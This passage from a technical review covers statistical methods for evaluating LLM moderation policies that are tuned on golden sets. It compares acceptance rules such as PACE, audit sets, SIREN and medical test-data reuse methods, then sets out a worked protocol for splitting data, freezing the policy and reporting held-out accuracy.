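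The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some changed their earlier grades. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with previous grades, so refusing to revise labels can preserve judgments that the graders no longer hold.

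Shankar and colleagues compare this drift to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they see more students' work, and to courts, where new cases raise new questions. They doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria. The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it can't show how long the drift lasts or how common it is among moderation experts. But experts in OpenAI's 2023 procedure relied on the same process when they used disagreements with GPT-4 to find ambiguous definitions.

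Leaving labels alone can also skew the results. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found label errors in ten widely used test sets and showed that a small increase in such errors could lead developers to choose the wrong model.

A team is therefore justified in changing labels when its experts change their minds, but if they have changed a rule, they need to apply the new rule to every post it affects. Suppose the golden set for the earlier policy on offers of prescription medicine includes 12 requests, such as "anyone got spare antibiotics?" The experts originally labelled all 12 as violating. The classifier allows seven of them, and the experts realise that the policy covers only offers. If they relabel just those seven, the classifier appears to be right on all 12, but under the new rule it is wrong about the five it flagged.

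It's hard to tell whether the experts have understood the policy better or have just adjusted to the classifier. Shankar and colleagues observed participants reinterpreting their criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior". Requiring most entities to be proper nouns, instead of all, might be a more sensible standard or just a lower one. The person making the change may not know which, so it helps if experts relabel posts without seeing the classifier's answers.

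Even if every change is an improvement, agreement with the revised labels doesn't measure accuracy on new content. Gelman and Loken describe a similar defence in psychology, where researchers admit that different data would have led to a different analysis but reply that "we found what we found". Gelman and Loken sympathise with this argument but point out that researchers who make it can no longer rely on the usual significance test.

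A safety team's experts can reach nearly 100% agreement with almost any classifier if they settle every disagreement by changing either the policy or the label. If they end up agreeing with the classifier on 194 of the 200 posts used to develop the policy, the team can truthfully report that agreement. To claim 97% accuracy on new posts, it would need to test the classifier on posts the experts did not discuss while developing the policy.

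## Tests of methods that correct the inflation

Researchers have proposed corrections with three aims: to keep fewer bad edits, to report an unbiased score, and to produce a better policy. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. If a team rejects every edit, it keeps no bad ones and its first draft's score stays unbiased, but the policy never improves. If the team instead keeps every edit that raises the score, then tests the final policy on 500 new posts, the score on those posts will be unbiased, but the policy may still contain several harmful edits.

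### PACE: betting on each disagreement

Most of the tuning loops described so far use *greedy acceptance*, which keeps a candidate if it scores higher than the current version. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a stricter rule that treats each decision as a series of bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the current version on the same example. If both are right or both are wrong, go to the next example.
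3. If only one is right, bet half the wealth on the candidate. The wealth rises by half if the candidate is right and falls by half if the current version is.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the examples run out first.

Suppose a redraft of a policy is right on the first two posts where the versions disagree, wrong on the third and right on the next eight. The wealth goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70, 8.54, 12.81, 19.22 and 28.83, so PACE accepts the redraft after the eleventh disagreement. If the versions disagree on 10% of posts, reaching that point takes about 110 posts. With no losses, PACE would have accepted the redraft after eight disagreements.

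If the redraft is no better than the current version, each bet is fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. A team that wants a limit of 1% would wait for a wealth of 100. The limit holds however often the team checks, unlike with an ordinary pass mark, so the team can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

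The drawback is that PACE rejects many good edits. The table shows how often each rule would keep an edit, given 200 posts and 20 disagreements:

| True effect of the edit | Greedy acceptance | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points worse | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| None | 41% | 2% |
| 3 points better | 88% | 20% |
| 5 points better | 99% | 53% |

More posts would help PACE accept larger improvements but not small ones. Betting half the wealth each time tends to shrink it unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the disagreements. An edit that disagrees with the current policy on 10% of posts and wins 60% of those disagreements makes the policy 2 points more accurate, but PACE would accept it less than half the time even with unlimited posts. Smaller bets would work better for such edits but would take longer to confirm obvious improvements.

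### PACE's results and its guarantee

Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models solving school maths problems. Another model proposed one prompt edit per round, and every round used the same 40 problems. Shawn checked the edits on 120 other problems, and counted an accepted edit as false if accuracy on those problems did not rise and as harmful if it fell.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was one large improvement that a good rule ought to find. The table shows averages over five runs:

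| Model and rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 |
| 3 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 |

PACE accepted the real improvement in every run and no other change. It also ran about 18% fewer evaluations, because it could stop early. The 20-point advantage with the larger model is within the noise, since the greedy results varied widely between runs. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems performed as well as PACE.

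An improvement of more than 50 points is easy to detect with any statistical test. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal would add about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. However, 17% of the edits that greedy acceptance kept were false.

The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE kept fewer than one. Under greedy acceptance, the weakest model lost 4.9 points and the strongest lost nothing overall, even though every edit kept for the strongest model was false.

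The 5% limit covers a single candidate tested on fresh examples. It doesn't cover a whole run, as Shawn acknowledges, so 20 useless candidates could still produce one false acceptance on average. Hu and Tang add that choosing the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the examples across rounds, invalidates the limit even for a single decision.

Reading the examples also voids it. If an editor reads eight errors in the golden set and writes an exception for each, the redraft will win eight bets in a row on those posts. PACE will then accept the redraft, even if the exceptions never apply to another post.

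### Stricter rules over whole runs

In their pre-registered study of models that rewrite their own instructions, Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- *McNemar's test* accepts a candidate only if it wins so many of the disagreements that luck would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.
- *Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.
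- The *calibrated gate* uses pilot runs to estimate how much rewrites usually help or harm. It accepts a candidate only if its score is higher and its expected true gain, given those estimates, is positive.

The table combines 32 runs for each rule and set size, across four combinations of model and task. Harmful edits are those that lowered held-out accuracy.

| Rule | Edits kept, 16 examples | Harmful | Held-out gain (points) | Edits kept, 64 examples | Harmful | Held-out gain (points) |
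|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 | 111 | 34 | 9.3 |
| McNemar's test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 28 | 5 | 7.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 | 60 | 16 | 8.6 |
| Calibrated gate | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 82 | 25 | 8.1 |

Every stricter rule kept fewer harmful edits than greedy acceptance, but none produced better instructions on average. With 16 examples, select-then-confirm and the calibrated gate did worse than greedy acceptance, though the differences could be due to chance. The rule based on McNemar's test scored 7 points lower than greedy acceptance on TREC with the smaller model and 12 points lower with the larger one. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, it kept no edits and scored no lower than greedy acceptance.

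Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions with fresh examples, not over whole runs, and the analysis was exploratory. With 16 examples, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02. A candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses to pass PACE, which rarely happens with 16 examples. With 64 examples, the two rules performed about equally. With 128, greedy acceptance was slightly better, raising accuracy by 0.50 points per decision compared with 0.43 for PACE.

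A variant of PACE with adjustable bets was tested over whole runs. It kept no edits with 16 examples. With 64, it kept eight edits in 18 runs, none of them harmful. Its average gains in three TREC settings were 16.0, 5.9 and 18.8 points, compared with 17.8, 15.4 and 21.3 for greedy acceptance. On Banking77 it left the instruction unchanged, while greedy acceptance lost almost 4 points in two of the three settings. These comparisons are rough because each setting had only three runs.

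### Why both results can hold

Shawn's case for PACE is mainly that it keeps fewer bad edits, and Hu and Tang's stricter rules also kept fewer. The disagreement is about whether keeping fewer bad edits improves the final result, and that depends on how many good edits the rule rejects.

In Shawn's experiments, a strict rule was unlikely to block much improvement, because one experiment had a single large improvement that was too big to miss and the other had none. On TREC, by contrast, when the Qwen2.5 models wrote their own rewrites, the first round produced only 38% to 54% of the final gain, and later edits produced the rest. A strict rule can block many of those later edits, while a greedy loop can make up for a bad edit by accepting better ones afterward.

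Greedy acceptance may also be stricter than it looks because of lock-in, where later versions have to beat an earlier lucky score. In one exploratory setting, Hu and Tang tried to remove lock-in by drawing new selection examples every round. The loop then kept 33 edits instead of 16, and the share of harmful edits rose from 25% to 39%. The final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the examples stayed the same. There were only three runs of each kind, and the runs with new examples had fewer usable candidates per round. The result is therefore weak evidence against new examples, though it shows that they don't guarantee a better instruction.

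On TREC, a better editor helped more than any acceptance rule. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote the rewrites for the smallest model, the gains from greedy acceptance rose from 14–24 points to 26–33. The stronger editor brought little or no improvement on Banking77 and GSM8K. With 16 selection examples, the final scores were still 14 to 22 points too high across the three tasks, so a stronger editor doesn't make the reported score more accurate.

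### Checking the gain on unused examples

A team can correct the gain it reports without changing its tuning loop. Hu and Tang did this by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on a small *audit set* that the loop had never used, and taking the difference as the gain.

They compared this estimate with the gain on 300 other held-out examples. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random noise.

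| How the gain was estimated | 16 selection examples | 64 selection examples | 256 selection examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Selection score, shrunk | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 16 unused examples | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 unused examples | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused examples | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection examples, the loop's estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average. An audit set of 64 examples removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Scoring the two instructions on this set took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used to score candidates. However, the average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so a single audit could easily miss a real improvement or show one that didn't exist.

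With 256 selection examples, the loop's own score had a smaller typical error than the 64-example audit, even though it was 1.8 points too high on average. A team with a large golden set therefore needs more than 64 audit examples to learn much from the audit. If the first draft and the final policy disagree on 10% of posts, the measured gain has a standard error of 4 points with 64 unused posts, 2 points with 250 and 1 point with 1,000. If they disagree on 20%, as they may after heavy revision, the team needs twice as many posts for the same precision.

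The shrunk score in the table needs no extra labels. It uses the loop's records to estimate how much of the difference between candidates' scores is real, then reduces each winner's lead over the other candidates in its round accordingly. This removed nearly all the bias on average. In individual settings with 16 selection examples, though, the corrected gain ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Shrinking removed too much on TREC, where the first edits were real improvements. It removed too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, because it can't detect an error that raises every candidate's score together.

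### SIREN: a score for a shortlist

SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, is for teams that have finished searching but still have several candidates to choose from. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist, so that nobody can add or edit a candidate.
2. Take a pool of labelled examples that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
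4. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Calculate a confidence interval with a *bootstrap*, which randomly changes how much each example counts, 2,000 times, to see how far the result moves.

Each split uses one group of examples to set the candidates' weights and a separate group to measure the result. The bootstrap also accounts for how those weights would have varied with different examples, which an ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score does not.

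Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions, using two prompt optimizers, 11 models and four search budgets. They compared it with scoring every candidate on the whole pool and reporting the highest score. The highest score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and optimizer, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of it. In 167 of 176 comparisons, SIREN also matched the reference on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with 109 for the highest score.

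These results overstate how well SIREN works, because its estimates were compared with the accuracy of its own weighted rule. At the setting used in the experiments, that rule gives almost equal weight to good and bad policies. If three policies were 90%, 85% and 70% accurate, their weights would be about 36%, 34% and 30%, and SIREN would report 82%, while a team that launched the best policy would get 90%.

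Another method in the same experiments gives a better estimate of the winner's curse. It also splits the pool repeatedly, but picks the single best candidate on one half and scores only that candidate on the other. Its averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score on the whole pool. The true inflation may be slightly smaller, since choosing on half the pool sometimes picks a worse candidate. Most of the 3.1-point gap in the worst case therefore came from the difference between deploying the best candidate and a weighted mixture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can combine the two effects.

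A lower *temperature* setting would bring SIREN closer to picking a single winner, but its mathematical guarantee requires the weights to change smoothly as scores change. When Zhang and colleagues simulated near-ties, intervals based on picking a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on smooth weights.

The interval also treats the search as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the team reran its optimizer and got a different shortlist. If the team has already settled on one policy, there is nothing to weight, and SIREN amounts to an ordinary held-out test.

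### Reused test sets in medical software

Makers of medical AI also have to test repeated updates with few labelled cases. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) points out that they would ideally evaluate each update on new, independent data. But Innolitics, a consultancy, warns that collecting a new test set would cost many companies between $100,000 and $500,000.

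*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to test a series of updates on one hidden test set. The developer learns only whether each update passed. Since each update can depend on the earlier results, a series of 15 tests could involve any of 32,767 updates. The simplest safe approach divides the permitted chance of error equally among all of these updates, so each test is allowed almost no chance of error.

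Their method instead recycles this error budget. When an update passes, its share moves to later tests. In the simplest version, the developer puts the whole budget on the first update, moves it to the next one after each pass, and stops testing at the first failure.

The difference is large on a golden set. Suppose a team tests a policy edit on 200 hidden posts, the old and new versions disagree on 20, and the permitted chance of error is 5%. If that 5% is divided into equal shares for a series of 15 tests, the new version must be correct on all 20 disagreements to pass. If the test can use the full 5%, 15 are enough. Feng and colleagues gain further statistical power by accounting for the similarity between successive updates, or between the actual updates and a plan that the developer fixes in advance.

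In the first simulation, a developer tried to overfit a test set of 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed updates made it worse. Testing each update separately, with a 10% chance of error, approved at least one in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated an improvement even though performance had fallen. The corrected methods kept the chance of any wrong approval to 10%.

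In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, equal shares approved an average of two updates, recycling approved 4.5, and the versions that also allowed for similarity approved 5 and 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order, but with smaller differences, on real data from 500 intensive care admissions, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

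A pass-or-fail test can still provide a figure to report. Feng and colleagues tested whether each update beat the original model by a set amount, and raised that amount after every approval. The last amount that an update beat is a cautious estimate of that update's improvement over the original.

Their guarantee, unlike PACE's, covers the whole series and allows the developer to reuse the test set. But the guarantee fails if the developer sees more than the permitted answers. In guidance that Innolitics quotes, the FDA similarly asks companies that want to reuse test data to control staff access to results for subgroups and individual cases. A team that reads the errors in its golden set would need a separate hidden set to use their method.

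Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021), in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*, adapted Thresholdout, which limits what a developer learns about a hidden test set and adds noise to the results. Their version reports AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Feng and colleagues cite this work among methods that need either a very large test set or a lot of noise.

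Replacing the test set avoids reuse but makes progress harder to measure, because the new cases may be easier or harder. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, recommend running the previous model on the new test set as well. If the score rises from 60% to 80% but the old model also scores 80% on the new cases, the new model is no better. In one of their simulations with chest X-rays, the highest score in a series of updates came more from an easier set of patients than from a better model. They also score each new model on earlier test sets, to check whether it has become worse at cases it used to get right.

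### The methods compared

None of these studies tuned a written moderation policy, so the observed results in the table come from other tasks.

| Method | Aim | Labels needed | Guarantee | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Keep fewer bad edits | The selection set; more for small gains | At most a 5% chance of accepting one useless candidate, on fresh examples | No false edits in the planted-instruction tests, but smaller gains when the improvement was modest |
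| McNemar's test, select-then-confirm and calibrated gate | Keep fewer bad edits and end with a better policy | The selection set; the gate also needs a large pilot set | None when the loop reuses its examples | Fewer harmful edits, but no better final instructions |
| Audit set | Report an honest gain | 64 unused examples in the main test; several hundred to detect small gains | No bias on average if tuning never uses the examples | Typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points with 16 selection examples |
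| SIREN | Report an honest score for a shortlist | A separate evaluation pool | An interval that is accurate for large pools, for its weighted rule and a finished search | Average within 0.2 points of its own target |
| Recycled error budget | Approve fewer bad updates across a series | A hidden test set; 100 to 800 cases in the experiments | A fixed limit on the chance of any wrong approval, if developers see only pass or fail | Approved 4.5 to 5.5 updates, compared with 2 for equal shares |
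| Thresholdout | Report honest scores during tuning | A training set and a very large hidden set | Answers within a set tolerance until the budget runs out | Prevented most overfitting with 10,000 hidden examples |

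## An evaluation protocol for a safety team

A team can report an honest accuracy figure if it keeps some labelled posts out of tuning altogether. Consider an invented team with 600 labelled posts, 150 of them violating, and a first draft of a policy that nobody has scored yet. Its protocol has eight steps:

1. Group related posts, then split the groups at random into a feedback set, a selection set and a held-out set.
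2. Decide who may read each set.
3. Write down the pass mark, the limit on candidates and the treatment of awkward cases.
4. Tune the policy on the feedback and selection sets.
5. Freeze the policy, the model and every setting.
6. Score the first draft and the final policy on the held-out set, once.
7. Recheck the labels without showing the experts the classifier's decisions.
8. Report the results, then sample live traffic.

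### Splitting the posts

The team puts 100 posts in the feedback set, 100 in the selection set and 400 in the held-out set. A quarter of each set is violating, so the held-out set has 100 violating posts and 300 allowed ones. Using two-thirds of the labels for testing may seem wasteful, but recall depends only on the violating posts, and small numbers of them give very imprecise results:

| Violating posts tested | 95% interval if the classifier catches 90% | Highest plausible miss rate if it misses none |
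|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 74–97% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 79–96% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 86–93% | 1.0% |

The last column is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate, equal to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) when a classifier catches all n violating posts. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5.8% would still catch 50 violating posts in a row 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 50 posts can't rule that rate out.

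The middle column uses score intervals, as do the examples in the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The more cautious "exact" method gives an interval of about 82% to 95% when 90 out of 100 are caught. The team can use either method if it chooses in advance.

Near-copies of a message must stay in the same set, and so must posts from the same account, conversation or spam campaign. Otherwise, the team might write a rule for one version of a scam and then test it on another. Separating posts by ID doesn't prevent this. Hu and Tang separated their sets by ID but still found 12 questions whose exact text appeared in both the held-out set and the tuning pool. At most two of the 600 held-out questions were affected in any run, and removing all 12 barely changed the results.

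The overlap can be much larger. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that detect fabricated academic references, many of them made by altering real ones. No fabricated reference in one of its two main public sets is an altered version of a genuine reference in the other. But in a hidden set, 109 of the 244 fabrications are altered versions of genuine references in the public data.

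Related posts also make the intervals in the table too narrow. Suppose the 100 violating posts come from 25 campaigns of four posts each, and the classifier's results within a campaign have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 posts then provide about as much evidence as 100 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 40 unrelated posts. The team can allow for this by calculating its intervals from random resamples of whole campaigns.

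### Who may read each set

| Set | What the policy's editors may see |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Posts, labels and errors |
| Selection | Each candidate's total score |
| Held-out | Nothing until the test is over |

The same limits apply to a language model that edits the policy, including an agent that could open the files itself. Someone outside the editing group should keep the held-out posts and run the final test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar arrangement at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen.

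Experts who labelled the held-out posts have read them, so they shouldn't edit the policy. In this team, two experts labelled all 600 posts, and two colleagues who have not read the held-out posts edit the policy. A team without spare experts can set aside unread posts at the start and label them after freezing the policy.

### Tuning and freezing

The team limits itself to 20 candidates in five rounds. It keeps any candidate that scores higher than the current policy on the selection set, because stricter rules such as PACE have reduced bad edits without reliably producing better final instructions. The best of 20 similar candidates may score about 4 points too high on 100 posts, but this does little harm as long as the team doesn't report that score as the policy's accuracy.

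Before the first edit, the team also sets a pass mark. It will use the final policy to send posts to human reviewers if the 95% interval for recall is entirely above 80% and the interval for the false positive rate is entirely below 8%.

The team then decides how to count missing and uncertain answers. The FDA advises against discarding uncertain results and suggests calculating performance twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 180 of 831 requests for a model to check a reference failed. The model's recall was 80.9% with the failed requests excluded, but would have been 64.4% if the researchers had counted them as "valid" verdicts.

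After tuning, the team freezes the policy text, model version, threshold, output format, number of runs per post and reasoning effort, which users of gpt-oss-safeguard can set to low, medium or high. The test should use the version that the team will launch, since a small change can affect the results more than the tuning did. When Kim and colleagues replaced their prompt with a shorter one, GPT-5.1's false positive rate fell from 58% to 21% on a sample of 150 references, but its recall fell from 91% to 72%. A team that shortens its policy after the test to save money therefore has a new, untested candidate.

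A hosted model can change even if the team edits nothing. Kim and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate at 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, and attribute such shifts to changes in the hosted service. A team can avoid most of these changes by running an open-weight model itself or using a dated version. Results will still vary somewhat between runs. Hu and Tang found that repeated runs of one instruction on the same model gave different results on up to 1.5% of items in their labelling tasks and 9.8% in school maths.

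### Opening the held-out set once

The team scores the first draft and the final policy on all 400 held-out posts at the same time. The final policy corrects 28 of the first draft's errors and makes 12 new ones, for a net gain of 16 posts, or 4.0 percentage points. The paired standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points.

Recall on the 100 violating posts rises from 83% to 90%. The final policy catches 11 posts that the first draft missed and misses four that the draft caught, so the interval for this gain runs from about −0.5 to 14.5 points. The team has good evidence that accuracy improved but can't be sure that recall did.

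The policy passes, since the interval for recall is 83% to 94% and the interval for the false positive rate is 2.3% to 6.9%. It wouldn't be suitable for automatic removal, because if 1% of the platform's posts are violating, then at a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 4% it would wrongly remove 4.4 posts for every violating post it removed.

If the policy had failed, the editors could have read its errors, but the 400 posts would then have become feedback data. The team would have needed a new held-out set before reporting the accuracy of another version, though it could still have used the old posts to edit and select later policies. Held-out posts become feedback data as soon as an editor reads a post, a list of errors or a model's summary of the errors.

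The team can test a second policy on the same posts if the editors learn only that the first one failed. It has to plan both tests in advance and divide the permitted 5% chance of error between them. With no misses among 100 violating posts, the upper limit on the miss rate then rises from 3.0% to 3.6%. More attempts would need a larger correction, such as the recycled error budget that Feng and colleagues developed for medical software.

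If the team finishes tuning with several candidates, it should run the held-out test only on the one with the highest selection score. Testing them all and reporting the best result would bring back the winner's curse, unless the team uses a method such as SIREN that accounts for the choice.

### HALLMARK's separate test

Kim and colleagues optimized a prompt on one set of references and reported results on another. They used GEPA to rewrite the prompt that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, used to detect fabricated references. GEPA optimized for balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of genuine references that the model did not flag. It scored prompts on 200 references and had no access to the 831 in the final test.

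| | 200 tuning references | 831 held-out references |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Optimized prompt | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| Gain | 10.0 points | 5.9 points |

About three-fifths of the gain carried over. The optimized prompt's score was 3.9 points too high on the tuning references, but that gap has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so this single run can't measure the inflation precisely. Kim and colleagues also told GEPA not to copy authors' names, titles or other details of the data into the prompt. They didn't run it without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

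Balanced accuracy can hide worse results on fabricated references behind better results on genuine ones. On the held-out set, the optimized prompt lowered the false positive rate from 46.8% to 22.4%, but it also lowered recall from 87.1% to 74.6%, missing about twice as many fabrications as the original prompt. A safety team should therefore report both recall and the false positive rate, even if it tuned for a single combined score.

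### Rechecking labels without seeing the classifier's decisions

With the final policy, the classifier's decisions differ from the experts' labels on 22 of the 400 held-out posts, and some of those labels may be wrong. Rechecking only these 22 posts could raise the score but not lower it, so the team mixes them with 78 posts chosen at random from those where the decision and label match. Two experts new to the posts then label all 100 without knowing the original labels or the classifier's decisions.

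Suppose they change six of the 22 disputed labels to match the classifier. They also find two posts among the 78 on which the original label and the classifier were both wrong. Since the 78 represent 378 agreements, those two posts stand for about 9.7. The corrected accuracy is

(378 + 6 − 9.7) / 400 = 93.6%

The original accuracy was 94.5%, and correcting only the disputed labels would have raised it to 96.0%. The FDA accepts this kind of partial recheck if the calculation adjusts for how the researchers chose the cases.

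The correction is imprecise because it depends on only two posts. Because of chance in the sample of 78, the corrected accuracy could be anywhere from about 88% to 95%. Rechecking all 400 posts would remove that uncertainty and take one expert less than seven hours at one minute per post.

The experts should judge posts by what the platform intends to prohibit, not by the exact wording of the tuned policy. Otherwise, the medicine policy's strange exception for relatives of people who have moved into care would count as correct by definition. If the platform's intent changed during tuning, the team should record the reason and relabel every affected held-out post before the test. It should then score both the first draft and the final policy against the new labels.

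### Finding rare violations in live traffic

The 600 posts contain far more violations than ordinary traffic, so the team can't use them to estimate what share of flagged posts will be actual violations after launch. They may also be out of date. A random sample of live posts avoids both problems but would contain very few violations. If 1% of live posts are violations, the team would have to label about 10,000 posts to find 100 violations.

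It is more efficient to sample some kinds of post more heavily. Many platforms already have a suitable way to divide them. OpenAI, for example, uses small classifiers with high recall to choose which content its slower policy-driven model should examine. Suppose a similar filter passes 100,000 of a week's million posts to the team's classifier, which flags 40,000 of them. The team samples each group separately:

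| Group | Posts in the week | Posts labelled | Violating posts found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 40,000 | 200 | 40 | 8,000 |
| Passed by the filter but not flagged | 60,000 | 800 | 12 | 900 |
| Never passed to the classifier | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each labelled post in the flagged group represents 200 posts, while each in the middle group represents 75. The team multiplies its counts by these weights and estimates that the system caught 8,000 of 8,900 violations, a recall of 90%. Without the weights, the recall estimate would be 40 out of 52, or 77%. The estimated false positive rate is 3.2%, and about 20% of flagged posts are violations.

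The last group may contain violations even if a check of 1,000 posts finds none. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.3%, or about 2,700 violations among 900,000 posts. At that rate, the system's recall would be only 69%, even before allowing for sampling error in the other two groups. Finding one violation among the 1,000 would lower the estimated recall from 90% to 82%.

To reduce the limit from 2,700 possible violations to 300, the team would have to label about 9,000 posts from the last group. A broader filter may be cheaper because the experts would label fewer posts, although the classifier would have to examine far more. If the filter left only 300,000 posts unchecked, finding no violations in 1,000 labelled posts from that group would limit the number missed there to about 900.

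The labellers shouldn't know which group a post came from, because knowing the classifier's decision might influence their labels. If the policy's editors don't read the sampled posts, the team can also use those posts, with their sampling weights, in its next held-out set.

### What to report

Consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Medical testing offers a useful model in the meantime. The FDA recommends giving each result as both a fraction and a percentage, with a 95% interval, and accounting for every case that the researchers planned to test, tested or left out. The team's report might contain:

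| Item | First draft | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection accuracy | 90/100 (90%; 83–94%) | 97/100 (97%; 92–99%) |
| Held-out accuracy | 362/400 (90.5%; 87–93%) | 378/400 (94.5%; 92–96%) |
| Held-out recall | 83/100 (83%; 74–89%) | 90/100 (90%; 83–94%) |
| Held-out false positive rate | 21/300 (7%; 5–10%) | 12/300 (4%; 2–7%) |

The interval for the final policy's selection accuracy doesn't account for the choice among 20 candidates, so it is too optimistic. Selection accuracy is still useful to report because readers can compare it with the held-out result. Here the selection accuracy was 2.5 points too high, and the gain was overstated by 3 points.

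The report should also include:

- the sizes of the three sets, and how the team grouped and split the posts
- the number of candidates and rounds, including candidates the team rejected
- who read each set, and which language models had access to it
- how many times the team scored anything on the held-out set
- the paired change from the first draft, with the number of errors corrected and the number introduced
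- the frozen policy, model version and settings, with the date of the test
- posts left out, failed requests, uncertain answers and changed labels
- the pass mark and when the team set it.

It is easy to lose count of rejected candidate policies when an automatic optimizer writes them, so the software should log each one during the run.

### Which steps have experimental support

| Step | Basis |
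|---|---|
| Report a held-out score | Experiments on other tasks, including those by Hu and Tang and Kim and colleagues |
| Use a separate feedback set | Reasoning and mixed experiments: reading test errors greatly inflated one hearsay score, but had little visible effect in Hu and Tang's loops |
| Keep related posts together | Reasoning, supported by duplicates found in real datasets |
| Let different people label and edit | Reasoning |
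| Keep any candidate that scores higher | Experiments with language models as editors |
| Freeze the model version | Measured changes in hosted models |
| Open the held-out set once | Mathematical proof, if the editors have learned nothing about the posts |
| Recheck agreements as well as disagreements | Mathematical reasoning and medical practice |
| Weight samples of live traffic | Standard sampling theory |

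Nobody has tested the whole protocol on a moderation policy. The 100/100/400 split is a judgement call. A team that cares more about improving its policy than measuring it might reasonably move 100 posts from the held-out set to the feedback set.

### Costs

The editors can read the errors on only 100 posts instead of 600, so they may miss whole types of violation. With 25 violating posts in the feedback set, there is a 28% chance that it contains no example of a type that makes up 5% of violations. The policy might then fail on that type in the held-out test, and the editors could fix the policy only by using up the held-out set.

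A smaller selection set can also lead to a worse policy. In Hu and Tang's question-sorting task, using 64 selection examples instead of 256 reduced the larger model's held-out gain by 0.6 points and the smaller model's by 5.7 points. The feedback set stayed the same size, so these results don't show the effect of giving editors fewer errors to read.

Delay is a more serious problem when a new harm is spreading. An editor can change a written policy in minutes, but finding and labelling several hundred new posts may take days. In an emergency, the team can launch an untested policy that only sends posts to human reviewers, and say that its accuracy is unknown. Labelling 200 randomly chosen flagged posts, at one minute each, would take a little over three hours and show roughly what share were false alarms. The team could measure recall later, before allowing automatic removal.

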